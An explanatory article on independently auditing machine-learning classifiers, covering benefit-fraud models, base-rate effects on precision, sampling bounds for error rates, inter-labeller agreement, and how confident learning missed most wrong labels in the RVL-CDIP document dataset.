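# Auditing Machine-Learning Classifiers for Label Errors, Drift and Anomalies in Use

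## What an independent audit of a classifier examines

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Banks use classifiers to find suspicious card payments, hospitals to identify patients whose condition may worsen, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. Most classifiers compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. The formula for the score comes from examples, each of which has a label, the category that somebody recorded as correct.

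In an independent audit, a party that neither builds nor runs a classifier examines it against stated criteria. The organisation that builds or runs the classifier is its provider. An auditor may check whether the labels were right, how often the classifier errs, and whether its error rate has risen since release. Diakopoulos (2026) cautions in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information, which somebody else has to act on before anything changes.

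Independent audits are still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which used five years of real decisions to audit a public employment agency's system, found comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems governments use in employment and welfare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

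### The life cycle of a fraud classifier

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a fraud classifier for Universal Credit advances since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and an advance is money that a new claimant receives before the first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* records 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The classifier flags requests that look risky, and a caseworker reviews each flagged request by hand.

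An auditor has to define what counts as a flag before counting flags. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what share of those referrals proved right. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures on referrals or their outcomes. The department evidently does not count a flag for manual review as a direct referral.

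The European Data Protection Board's checklist for auditors, EDPB (2024), divides the life of a machine-learning system into training, operation and the decisions that follow, with later evolution as a possible fourth stage. Problems can begin before any of these stages, with the labels. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the DWP's advances classifier learned from historical claimant data and fraud referrals. A referral records only that somebody suspected fraud. If referrals serve as the labels, the classifier learns to find people who resemble those staff suspected in the past.

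Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited a Latin American government's model that scores 3.9 million children for risk. Officials presented the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but the model's target was entry into a programme that separates children from their families. The auditors tested five candidate targets and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without ever entering such a programme, and they appear as negatives in the training data.

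Confirmed outcomes make better labels, but they still contain errors. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that fraud investigators can disagree about the same case. Undetected fraud is harder to deal with. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that in card payments, investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. The bank relies on customers to report any other fraudulent charges, which may take several days, and some customers rarely check their statements. Fraud that nobody reports can enter the next training set labelled as legitimate.

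Developers train a model by fitting it to labelled examples, and leaving people out of those examples is a common source of error. The child-risk model's developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without parental information, from both training and testing, but the government still scored those children every month. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the National Audit Office's summary of joint work with public auditors in four other European countries, lists two typical failures: developers optimise a numerical measure of performance at the expense of compliance, transparency and fairness, and the officials responsible for the decision may not tell the developers what they require.

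The next choice is the threshold, and lowering it catches more fraud but also stops more honest people. The choice often depends on staffing as much as on principle. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) models inspectors who can examine only a fixed fraction of incoming transactions, and measures the share of all fraud that falls within that fraction. Cutting the number of caseworkers can therefore increase the amount of missed fraud even if the model doesn't change.

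Once in use, a classifier meets cases that may differ from those in its training data. Another of the department's systems, which flags housing benefit claims, performed much worse in live use than in its pilot. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two of every three "high risk" cases that staff reviewed in the pilot involved the wrong amount of benefit. Over the following three years of live use, according to a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, and about £4.4 million was spent on checks that saved no money. The pilot may have drawn on unusual claims, the claimants may have changed, or staff may have applied the score differently at scale. An auditor would need the case records to determine the cause.

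Finally, the provider updates the model, usually with labels that the previous version helped to produce. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes how an alert triggers an investigation, whose outcome is used both to measure the system's success and to add to the new set of labelled transactions. A type of fraud that the old model never flags is seldom labelled, so the new model has little chance to learn it. One remedy is to review some cases at random, whatever their scores. The department compared its advances classifier with a randomised control group and found it about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk.

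### Error rates and the base-rate problem

A yes/no decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a fraudulent claim that the classifier flags, and a false positive is an honest claim that it flags. A false negative, or miss, is a fraudulent claim that it does not flag, and a true negative is an honest claim that it does not flag.

Suppose a department receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its classifier catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest claims.

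| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the classifier flags, which here is 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it lets through, which is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. So although the error rates seem good, about eleven of every twelve flagged claims are honest. This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so the 1% of honest claims that are flagged (9,990) far outnumber the 90% of fraudulent claims that are caught (900).

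In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all claims that are fraudulent), d the share of fraud caught and f the false positive rate, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The same classifier would have a precision of 48% at a base rate of 1% and 91% at a base rate of 10%. An auditor therefore cannot infer much about precision in one population from a figure measured in another where fraud is more or less common. To make half the flags right at the original base rate of 0.1%, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

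Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The classifier in the example decides 98.99% of claims correctly, but a rule that flagged no claims would be right 99.9% of the time. The audit of the child-risk model found a subtler version of the same problem. The provider's headline figure was an area under the curve of 0.94, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This figure measures how well the model ranks children across all thresholds. At the threshold in use, the model detected 73% of the children whom the state later separated from their families.

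The same figures imply a low precision, around 4%. Separation affected roughly 3 children in 1,000, and the system suggested alerts for the 5% with the highest scores, or 50 in 1,000. If it found 73% of the 3 affected children, about 2 of those 50 alerts were correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a false alert does, which is little if it leads to an offer of family support but can be a great deal if it stops a payment.

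Developers can also deliberately accept lower precision to miss fewer cases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate. It predicted that 31.2% of men would die in hospital, while 17.4% did. This deliberate overprediction kept false negatives at 5 to 6%.

The public figures for the Universal Credit classifier don't establish its precision, because "three times as effective" as random selection is only a ratio. If it means three times as many fraudulent requests per review, and 1 in 100 randomly chosen requests is fraudulent, then 97 of every 100 flagged requests come from honest people. In the worked example above, most flags are wrong even though they are about 83 times as productive as random checks.

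Its miss rate is no easier to determine. Over three years, the classifier identified around 7,000 requests that staff went on to reject, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The department estimated that between zero and £60 million of fraud remained in 2024–25. The classifier and the department's other controls have stopped almost all the fraud if the true figure is near zero, but the classifier stops only a few per cent of it if the figure is near £60 million.

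### What a sample can establish

Auditors can rarely check every case, so they check a random sample and accept some sampling error. Suppose an auditor draws 100 flagged claims from the example and finds that 8 are fraudulent. The estimated precision is 8%, but another 100 claims would probably have given a different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies between samples. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of cases, which gives 2.7 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 3% to 13%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value for about 95 of every 100 samples. A sample of 1,000 claims would narrow the interval to about 6% to 10%. Because the standard error depends on the square root of n, halving the interval's width takes four times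 as many cases.

This formula fails when the sample contains no errors, since it then gives a standard error of zero, as if the auditor were certain. A short derivation gives a better answer. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

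(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If an audit finds no errors in 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it finds none in 3,000 cases, the rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

Finding no errors in a random sample is weak evidence when the errors are rare. In the example, 100 of the 989,110 claims that the classifier did not flag are fraudulent. An auditor who checks 3,000 of these unflagged claims at random will find no fraud about three times in four. By the 3/n rule, the fraud rate among unflagged claims could then still be as high as 0.1%, or about 989 claims. Since the classifier caught 900 fraudulent claims, 989 misses would mean a miss rate of 52%, so the auditor could not rule out that the classifier misses half of all fraud.

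The rule also assumes that the checks are correct and that the cases are drawn at random, so it does not apply to cases the provider picked. If reviewers overlook one fraudulent claim in three, each check is only two-thirds as likely to expose an error, and the limit rises from 3/n to 4.5/n.

### Audit, evaluation and monitoring

In pre-release evaluation, a provider normally tests a classifier on labelled examples kept out of training. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that such tests give a narrow view because data shift after release, users respond to the system's outputs, and the model is only one part of a longer chain of software and people. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, describe it as collecting and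 analysing data from the running system to check whether it still works as expected.

An audit differs from evaluation and monitoring in the auditor's independence and the stated criteria. It can take place before or after release, once or continuously. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word than "audit" when a product team examines its own system. The housing benefit case contains all these elements. The pilot was an evaluation, the outcomes of live reviews were raw data for monitoring, and the public learned of the discrepancy because an outside campaign group obtained the figures under freedom of information law.

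Auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same data by using different criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica found unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group. An auditor who does not choose the criterion beforehand can pick the one that gives a convenient verdict.

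### Who audits, and with what access

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the provider. An internal team conducts a first-party audit. The team usually has good access and can get problems fixed, but it seldom publishes its findings. In one case that did become public, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. A contractor conducts a second-party audit. An outsider with no contractual tie to the provider conducts a third-party audit, and ProPublica's work on COMPAS is the best-known example.

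Labels such as "third-party audit" can be misused. The recruitment company pymetrics funded an audit of its own screening product, and several of its employees were co-authors. When the company promoted the result as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter. Contract auditors can count as independent in the sense used here because they do not build or run the system, but it is harder for them to stay independent when the provider chooses and pays them.

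Auditors' access varies just as much. The narrowest kind is black-box access, where the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. For a fraud classifier, this could show whether changing only a claimant's age changes the decision. It could not show the precision of the classifier's flags in real use, since invented claims have no true outcome and may not resemble the real mix of claims. Godinot notes in *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box* that collecting real interactions from users would be easiest for an auditor, but that concerns about privacy and computing costs lead auditors to query the system directly.

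An auditor with records of past scores, decisions and review outcomes can compute the error rates defined above and look for wrong labels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to training data, logs, source code and documentation as "outside-the-box" access, separate from access to the model. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights and architecture, and gray-box access gives a partial view of these internals.

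Poor data can make an audit unreliable. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health-care coverage. The simulated auditors compared error rates and other measures between groups, which is about the simplest task in the field. Even so, their estimates could become unreliable when the provider trimmed or anonymised individual records to protect privacy.

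Seeing inside a model sometimes helps an auditor less than making more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate how far each one's average prediction differed between two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the typical error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Access mattered more than the number of queries when the task was to detect a provider who answers a query with the result for a different input. Auditors who saw only final predictions did no better than chance at this, however many queries they made. The classifiers had only five input variables, so the exact figures will not carry over to a benefits system. It is still plausible that an auditor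 who trusts the outputs needs more cases before deeper access, because error rates are a property of outputs.

### Why monitoring after release is hard

An auditor who arrives years after release depends heavily on what the provider has measured since. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a report on the state of this monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The report mainly covers generative AI, which produces text or images, but Rao, Keller and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

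They divide monitoring into six areas: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A classifier's error rate belongs under functionality, which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. In this area, practitioners lacked agreed baselines and limits on how far performance may move before someone steps in. Practitioners also found it hard to detect drift (a change over time in the inputs or in which labels are correct) and expensive to follow a system long enough to see slow decline.

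Other obstacles affect every area. Practitioners had no trusted standards for methods or tools, and measures that suit one use may not suit another. Logs can contain personal data. Monitoring costs money and needs scarce specialists, while competition rewards a fast release. Participants agreed that monitoring is needed but not on who should do it, how often, or which pre-release test measures still make sense after release. One participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit.

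The workshop evidence consists of anonymous remarks recorded in the organisers' notes. It is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how often monitoring fails. Naveed and colleagues found that, of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in a live system. An auditor who finds a monitoring tool in place therefore has little published evidence that it would have raised an alarm when it should have.

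The most basic barrier for classifiers, among those Rao and colleagues record, is the shortage of reliable labels after release. Correct answers often arrive late or cost a lot to obtain, and for some decisions they never arrive. Without them, neither the provider nor an auditor can calculate a miss rate or a false positive rate directly.

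## Finding wrong labels

An auditor who has labels still has to check whether they are correct. Apart from deliberate corruption, labels go wrong in four ways, and a check that catches one kind of error can be useless against another.

The simplest labelling error is a slip that the labeller would correct on a second look. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, contains frogs labelled as cats, according to *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2024).

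Competent labellers disagree on other cases no matter how much time they take. One fraud investigator may read a series of irregular deposits as undeclared earnings, and another as loans from relatives. A second opinion reveals the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether to take the majority view, ask a senior reviewer or leave such cases out of the score.

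Sometimes nobody has defined the categories. Researchers test document classifiers on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". Its creators published no definitions of the categories (Larson and Leach, 2026, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*). Scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice", and neither label was right or wrong until somebody wrote a rule for cheques.

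### A correct record of the wrong thing

A label can also accurately record something other than what the provider wants to find. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that one widely used algorithm predicted health-care costs. Cost is easy to measure, and sick people generally cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, so the system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients.

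Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

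Checking every cost against the bills might have turned up no mistakes. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, which measure illness more directly than spending does. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want every audit to record who chose the target, which alternatives were considered, and why the chosen measure represents the real aim. The Latin American child-risk model had the same fault.

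### Checks during labelling

Labellers use written criteria to decide where one category ends and the next begins. Larson and Leach drafted theirs after reading 1,000 documents from each of the 16 categories, and revised them over about two years of further review. When the same type of document appeared under two labels, they usually assigned it to the category where it was more common. Cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they read and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so cheques now count as budgets. Criteria make labels consistent, but labellers can still slip, and a rule that puts a boundary in the wrong place leads every labeller to make the same error.

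In double labelling, two people label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. If each slips at random on 5% of yes/no cases, both slip on the same case only 0.25% of the time, so almost every slip shows up as a disagreement. Mistakes that both labellers share do not show up, for example when both learned the same wrong rule.

The raw rate of agreement can mislead when one category is rare. Suppose two investigators each review the same 1,000 claims and each call 100 of them fraudulent. They agree on 50 fraudulent claims and 850 honest ones, so they agree on 90% of claims. Yet each investigator confirmed only half of the other's fraud findings. Two people who picked 100 claims each at random would also agree on most claims, because most claims would land in neither pile. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

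κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if the two investigators had labelled independently at the same rates. In the example, pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each investigator had called half the claims fraudulent, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Kappas from populations with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

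Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers. Larson and Leach report a kappa of 0.74, conventionally considered substantial agreement, on 1,500 documents from five of their categories. Five annotators reached 0.918 on the narrower question of whether a page contained sensitive personal data. Neither figure measures whether the labels were correct, because kappa only compares labellers with each other. Clerks copying costs from the same bills would score close to 1 whether or not those costs were the right labels.

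Hidden test items check labellers against an outside standard. A manager mixes in cases that experts have already settled, without telling the labellers which ones they are, and uses the results to estimate each labeller's error rate. These estimates are rough because there are usually few hidden items. By the 3/n rule, a labeller who gets all 100 hidden items right could still be wrong about 3% of the time. The cases experts have settled also tend to be clear ones, so good results on them are weak evidence of accuracy on hard cases. And because the experts use the same criteria as the labellers, their answers share any fault in the definitions or the target.

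### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a yes/no classifier is 95% accurate, and an auditor scores it on labels that are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier matches the label when both are right, in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases. It also matches when both are wrong, in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, because there is only one wrong answer. The classifier therefore appears to be 86% accurate. A perfect classifier would appear to be 90% accurate.

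If a is the true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

and an auditor who knows e can work backwards: a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). In the example, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back 0.95. Wrong labels also shrink the gaps between classifiers. Two classifiers that really differ by 2 percentage points appear to differ by 1.6.

This correction assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, which is often false when the classifier has learned from labels with the same faults as the ones used to score it. The classifier appears to be 95% accurate if all of its mistakes fall on wrongly labelled cases, because it then matches the label every time it errs, and 85% accurate if none do. To correct a score, the auditor has to know both how many labels are wrong and how far the two kinds of error overlap.

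Label errors distort measured performance most for rare categories. The fraud classifier from the earlier example catches 90% of the 1,000 fraudulent claims among 1,000,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If 1% of labels are wrong, at random, 990 fraudulent claims keep their correct label, but 9,990 honest claims are labelled "fraud". The classifier flags 891 of those fraudulent claims and about 100 of those honest ones, or 991 of the 10,980 claims labelled as fraud. Its measured detection rate is therefore 9%, although its real one is 90%.

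### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors and developers look for ways to pick out suspicious ones. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released as free software. It compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples from the same dataset.

The first step is to obtain out-of-sample probabilities, because a model tested on its own training examples could have memorised the wrong labels. The user splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the fourth, then repeats this for each of the other parts, so that every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

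Each class then gets its own threshold. The threshold for "fraud" is the average probability of fraud that the model gives to examples labelled as fraud, and the threshold for "honest" is calculated the same way. The thresholds are separate because a model can consistently give higher probabilities to one class than to another, especially when one is much more common.

The method then counts an example towards a class if the example's probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If an example reaches more than one threshold, it counts towards whichever of those classes has the highest probability. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out. Here are ten invented claims, four labelled as fraud and six as honest.

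| Claim | Label | Probability of fraud | Probability of honest | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fraud |
| 2 | Fraud | 0.85 | 0.15 | Fraud |
| 3 | Fraud | 0.70 | 0.30 | Fraud |
| 4 | Fraud | 0.15 | 0.85 | Honest |
| 5 | Honest | 0.80 | 0.20 | Fraud |
| 6 | Honest | 0.30 | 0.70 | Neither |
| 7 | Honest | 0.15 | 0.85 | Honest |
| 8 | Honest | 0.10 | 0.90 | Honest |
| 9 | Honest | 0.10 | 0.90 | Honest |
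| 10 | Honest | 0.05 | 0.95 | Honest |

The fraud threshold is 0.65, the average of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.15. The honest threshold is 0.75, the average of the last six figures in the "honest" column. Claim 6 reaches neither threshold, so only the other nine claims go into a count matrix.

| | Counts as fraud | Counts as honest |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fraud | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled honest | 1 | 4 |

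The two claims off the diagonal, 4 and 5, are the suspected errors. To estimate the number of errors in the whole dataset, the method scales each row up to the total number of claims with that label. The second row covers five of the six claims labelled honest, so its one suspected error counts as 6/5 = 1.2. The estimate is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 errors in ten labels, or 22%.

Finally, the method ranks the examples by a score and removes the lowest. A common score is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Claim 4 scores 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 and claim 5 scores −0.60, while the next lowest, claim 6, scores +0.40. Since the estimate is 2.2 errors, the developer would drop claims 4 and 5 and retrain. An auditor would more likely send both to a reviewer, because the given labels could be correct.

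Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions. The model's probabilities may be off, but each must stay on the correct side of its threshold. In their example, a picture of a dog is labelled "fox", the ideal probability for "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8. The model's probability for "dog" can therefore be up to 0.1 too low before the method risks missing the error.

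The proof also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, an honest claim from a self-employed person with irregular income is exactly as likely to carry a false "fraud" label as one from a salaried clerk. Jakubik and colleagues distinguish this class-dependent noise from instance-dependent noise, which also depends on features of the individual case. The assumption allows for labellers confusing donkeys with horses more than with cars, but they also make more mistakes on blurred pictures than on sharp ones, which violates it.

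A violation of the assumption can hide errors completely. Suppose staff label nearly every self-employed claimant with irregular income as fraudulent. The model learns the pattern and gives such claims a 0.9 probability of fraud. The label and the model agree, so each claim counts as correctly labelled. Out-of-sample prediction doesn't help, because staff labelled all four parts of the data the same way.

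Early tests of the method could not reveal this weakness. Northcutt and colleagues measured how well it found errors by randomly switching labels in CIFAR-10 at rates that depended only on the class, which guaranteed that the errors satisfied the assumption. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several error-finding methods on mistakes that people had made when marking objects in photographs. The best method reached an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found, of 59.3% on one dataset and 43.5% on another. All the methods seemed to perform worse than they had in earlier work on artificial errors.

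### From flagged test sets to a full review

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) carried out the first systematic survey of label errors in popular test sets, the labelled examples that researchers hold back to score their models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten datasets of images, text and audio. They showed flagged examples to five paid online workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of sketches.

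Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models. On the mislabelled examples, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a small model would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled examples rose by 6%.

The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average. The rest were false alarms, such as a photo of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. Even when all five workers agreed on a new label, it was not always correct. The study could not show how many errors the method had missed, because the workers did not check any unflagged examples.

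Larson and Leach published such a check in 2026, after a team had reviewed all 400,000 documents in RVL-CDIP. The pages come from litigation against the American tobacco industry, and library staff probably assigned the original labels long before anyone considered training a classifier on them. By the time of the audit, the best published model matched 98.8% of the test labels, which made the task look nearly solved.

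Seven undergraduate volunteers did the review over about two years. Each received batches of 1,000 documents from a single category, with the written criteria, and answered "yes" if a document clearly met them, "no" if it clearly did not, and "unsure" if it was ambiguous. The project lead re-examined every "no" and "unsure" answer, but only a sample of the "yes" answers. Any remaining mistakes are therefore more likely to be wrong labels that the team missed than correct labels that it marked as wrong.

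The team found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In roughly half of these, the document fitted none of the 16 categories. In most of the others, a different category was correct, and in the rest, several categories applied. A further 1% stayed ambiguous.

| Category | Fits no category | Another category is right | Several categories fit | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.32% | 15.51% | 0.42% | 31.26% |
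| Budget | 4.93% | 8.48% | 3.94% | 17.35% |
| Invoice | 5.83% | 8.52% | 0.60% | 14.94% |
| Questionnaire | 7.38% | 5.98% | 1.09% | 14.44% |
| Form | 4.54% | 3.60% | 6.10% | 14.25% |
| Handwritten | 9.50% | 2.12% | 1.03% | 12.66% |
| Scientific report | 2.90% | 4.09% | 5.17% | 12.16% |
| Email | 8.12% | 1.27% | 0.12% | 9.51% |
| News article | 3.51% | 4.50% | 0.54% | 8.55% |
| Advertisement | 5.89% | 0.60% | 1.62% | 8.12% |
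| Memo | 3.11% | 1.72% | 1.12% | 5.96% |
| Presentation | 3.26% | 1.34% | 0.87% | 5.47% |
| Scientific publication | 2.15% | 2.39% | 0.00% | 4.54% |
| File folder | 3.33% | 0.16% | 0.52% | 4.01% |
| Specification | 1.55% | 1.13% | 0.74% | 3.42% |
| Resume | 1.47% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 1.48% |
| All | 5.17% | 3.84% | 1.49% | 10.51% |

The errors followed patterns that come from unclear boundaries between categories more than from carelessness. The reviewers moved 3,878 documents out of the letter category, 3,253 of them to memos, but moved only 92 from memos to letters. They also moved documents between budgets and invoices, 1,499 one way and 1,846 the other.

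The auditors wrote the criteria, and another team might have defined some categories differently. Larson and Leach say that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear and contributes more to their error rate than any other. Even so, treating all 3,253 relabelled letters as correct would lower the overall rate only from 10.5% to about 9.7%.

### What confident learning missed

Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, where they could now compare its results with the review's. The review had found a wrong or ambiguous label on 4,719 of these pages, or 11.8%. They repeated the test with eleven different models, each trained on the original labels.

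| | Human review | Confident learning, across eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 11.8% | 2.0% to 6.0% |
| Share of pages flagged | – | 2.2% to 6.6% |
| Share of flags that were right | – | 39.7% to 57.1% |
| Share of wrong labels found | – | 10.5% to 22.8% |

The method underestimated the error rate by a factor of two to six and found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels. Counting ambiguous pages as errors does not explain the shortfall, because the method found only 11% to 26% of the pages for which the reviewers had settled on a different category. A cruder rule, flagging every page where the model's prediction differs from the label, found more of the errors (23.5% to 38.4%) with only slightly lower precision.

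The method also did poorly where errors were most common. About 31% of the test pages labelled "letter" had a wrong or ambiguous label, and the method found 12% of those. It found 5% of such labels among emails and 40% among presentations, its best result.

The most accurate of the eleven models, LayoutLMv3, was the worst at finding errors. Its predictions matched 94.8% of the original test labels, partly because it had learned to repeat the mistakes in them. The reviewers gave a new category to 1,166 test pages, and for these pages LayoutLMv3 predicted the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the corrected one 16%. A simple word-counting model predicted the old label 57% of the time.

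Some scans contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labelled "advertisement". The auditors trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 predicted "advertisement" for each of the 54 such pages in the test set. For the 43 pages that already had that label, the predictions matched the label, so the method had no basis for flagging them.

Models can repeat wrong labels even when a page's content doesn't support them. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on 92% of the documents. The codes record where a page sat in the archive, and pages filed together often received the same label, right or wrong. A classifier that used only these codes was 69% accurate. When the auditors erased the codes from the test pages, image classifiers lost 12 to 18 percentage points of accuracy on pages that were ambiguous, fitted no category or fitted several,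 but only 2 to 4 points on the rest.

Here, classifier errors overlap with label errors, which makes accuracy scores hard to correct. If the two kinds of error were independent, no model could match much more than 90% of these labels. A model that matches 98.8% must be reproducing most of the wrong ones. Larson and Leach found that 35% of the test set has near-copies among the training pages, which makes the wrong labels easier to reproduce.

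The wrong labels did more damage on documents from other sources. The auditors collected 1,002 such pages and used them to compare models trained on the original labels with models trained on the corrected ones. LayoutLMv3 scored 83.7% with the original labels and 97.2% with the corrected ones, and the seven image classifiers gained between 10 and 16 points. On the original test set, correcting the labels and retraining had improved LayoutLMv3 by less than 3 points, so a provider who looked only at that test set would have seen little reason to pay for a review.

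### Audits that rely on automatic flagging

A low count of flagged labels is weak evidence that the labels are good. With its default settings and a strong model, confident learning would have estimated RVL-CDIP's label error rate at 2%, and a provider could report that figure in good faith.

Checking the flagged labels does not show how many errors the method missed. Reviewers confirmed about half of the flags in both the 2021 study and RVL-CDIP, but in RVL-CDIP the method had missed more than three-quarters of the errors. The 2021 estimate of 3.3% was a lower bound, and the true error rate could be several times higher if the ten test sets contain errors as systematic as RVL-CDIP's.

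Flagging is still a good way to find errors to fix. In RVL-CDIP, a flagged page was three to five times as likely to have a wrong label as a page drawn at random. Estimating how many errors there are also requires a random sample of the unflagged cases. Suppose a tool flags 2,000 of 40,000 labels, and reviewers confirm that 1,000 of them are wrong. Counting only these gives an error rate of 2.5%. The reviewers then check a random 400 of the 38,000 unflagged cases and find 40 wrong labels, or 10%. That implies about 3,800 more errors, with a 95% interval from roughly 2,700 to 4,900. The estimated total is about 4,800 errors, or 12% of all labels, and the tool found only about a fifth of them.

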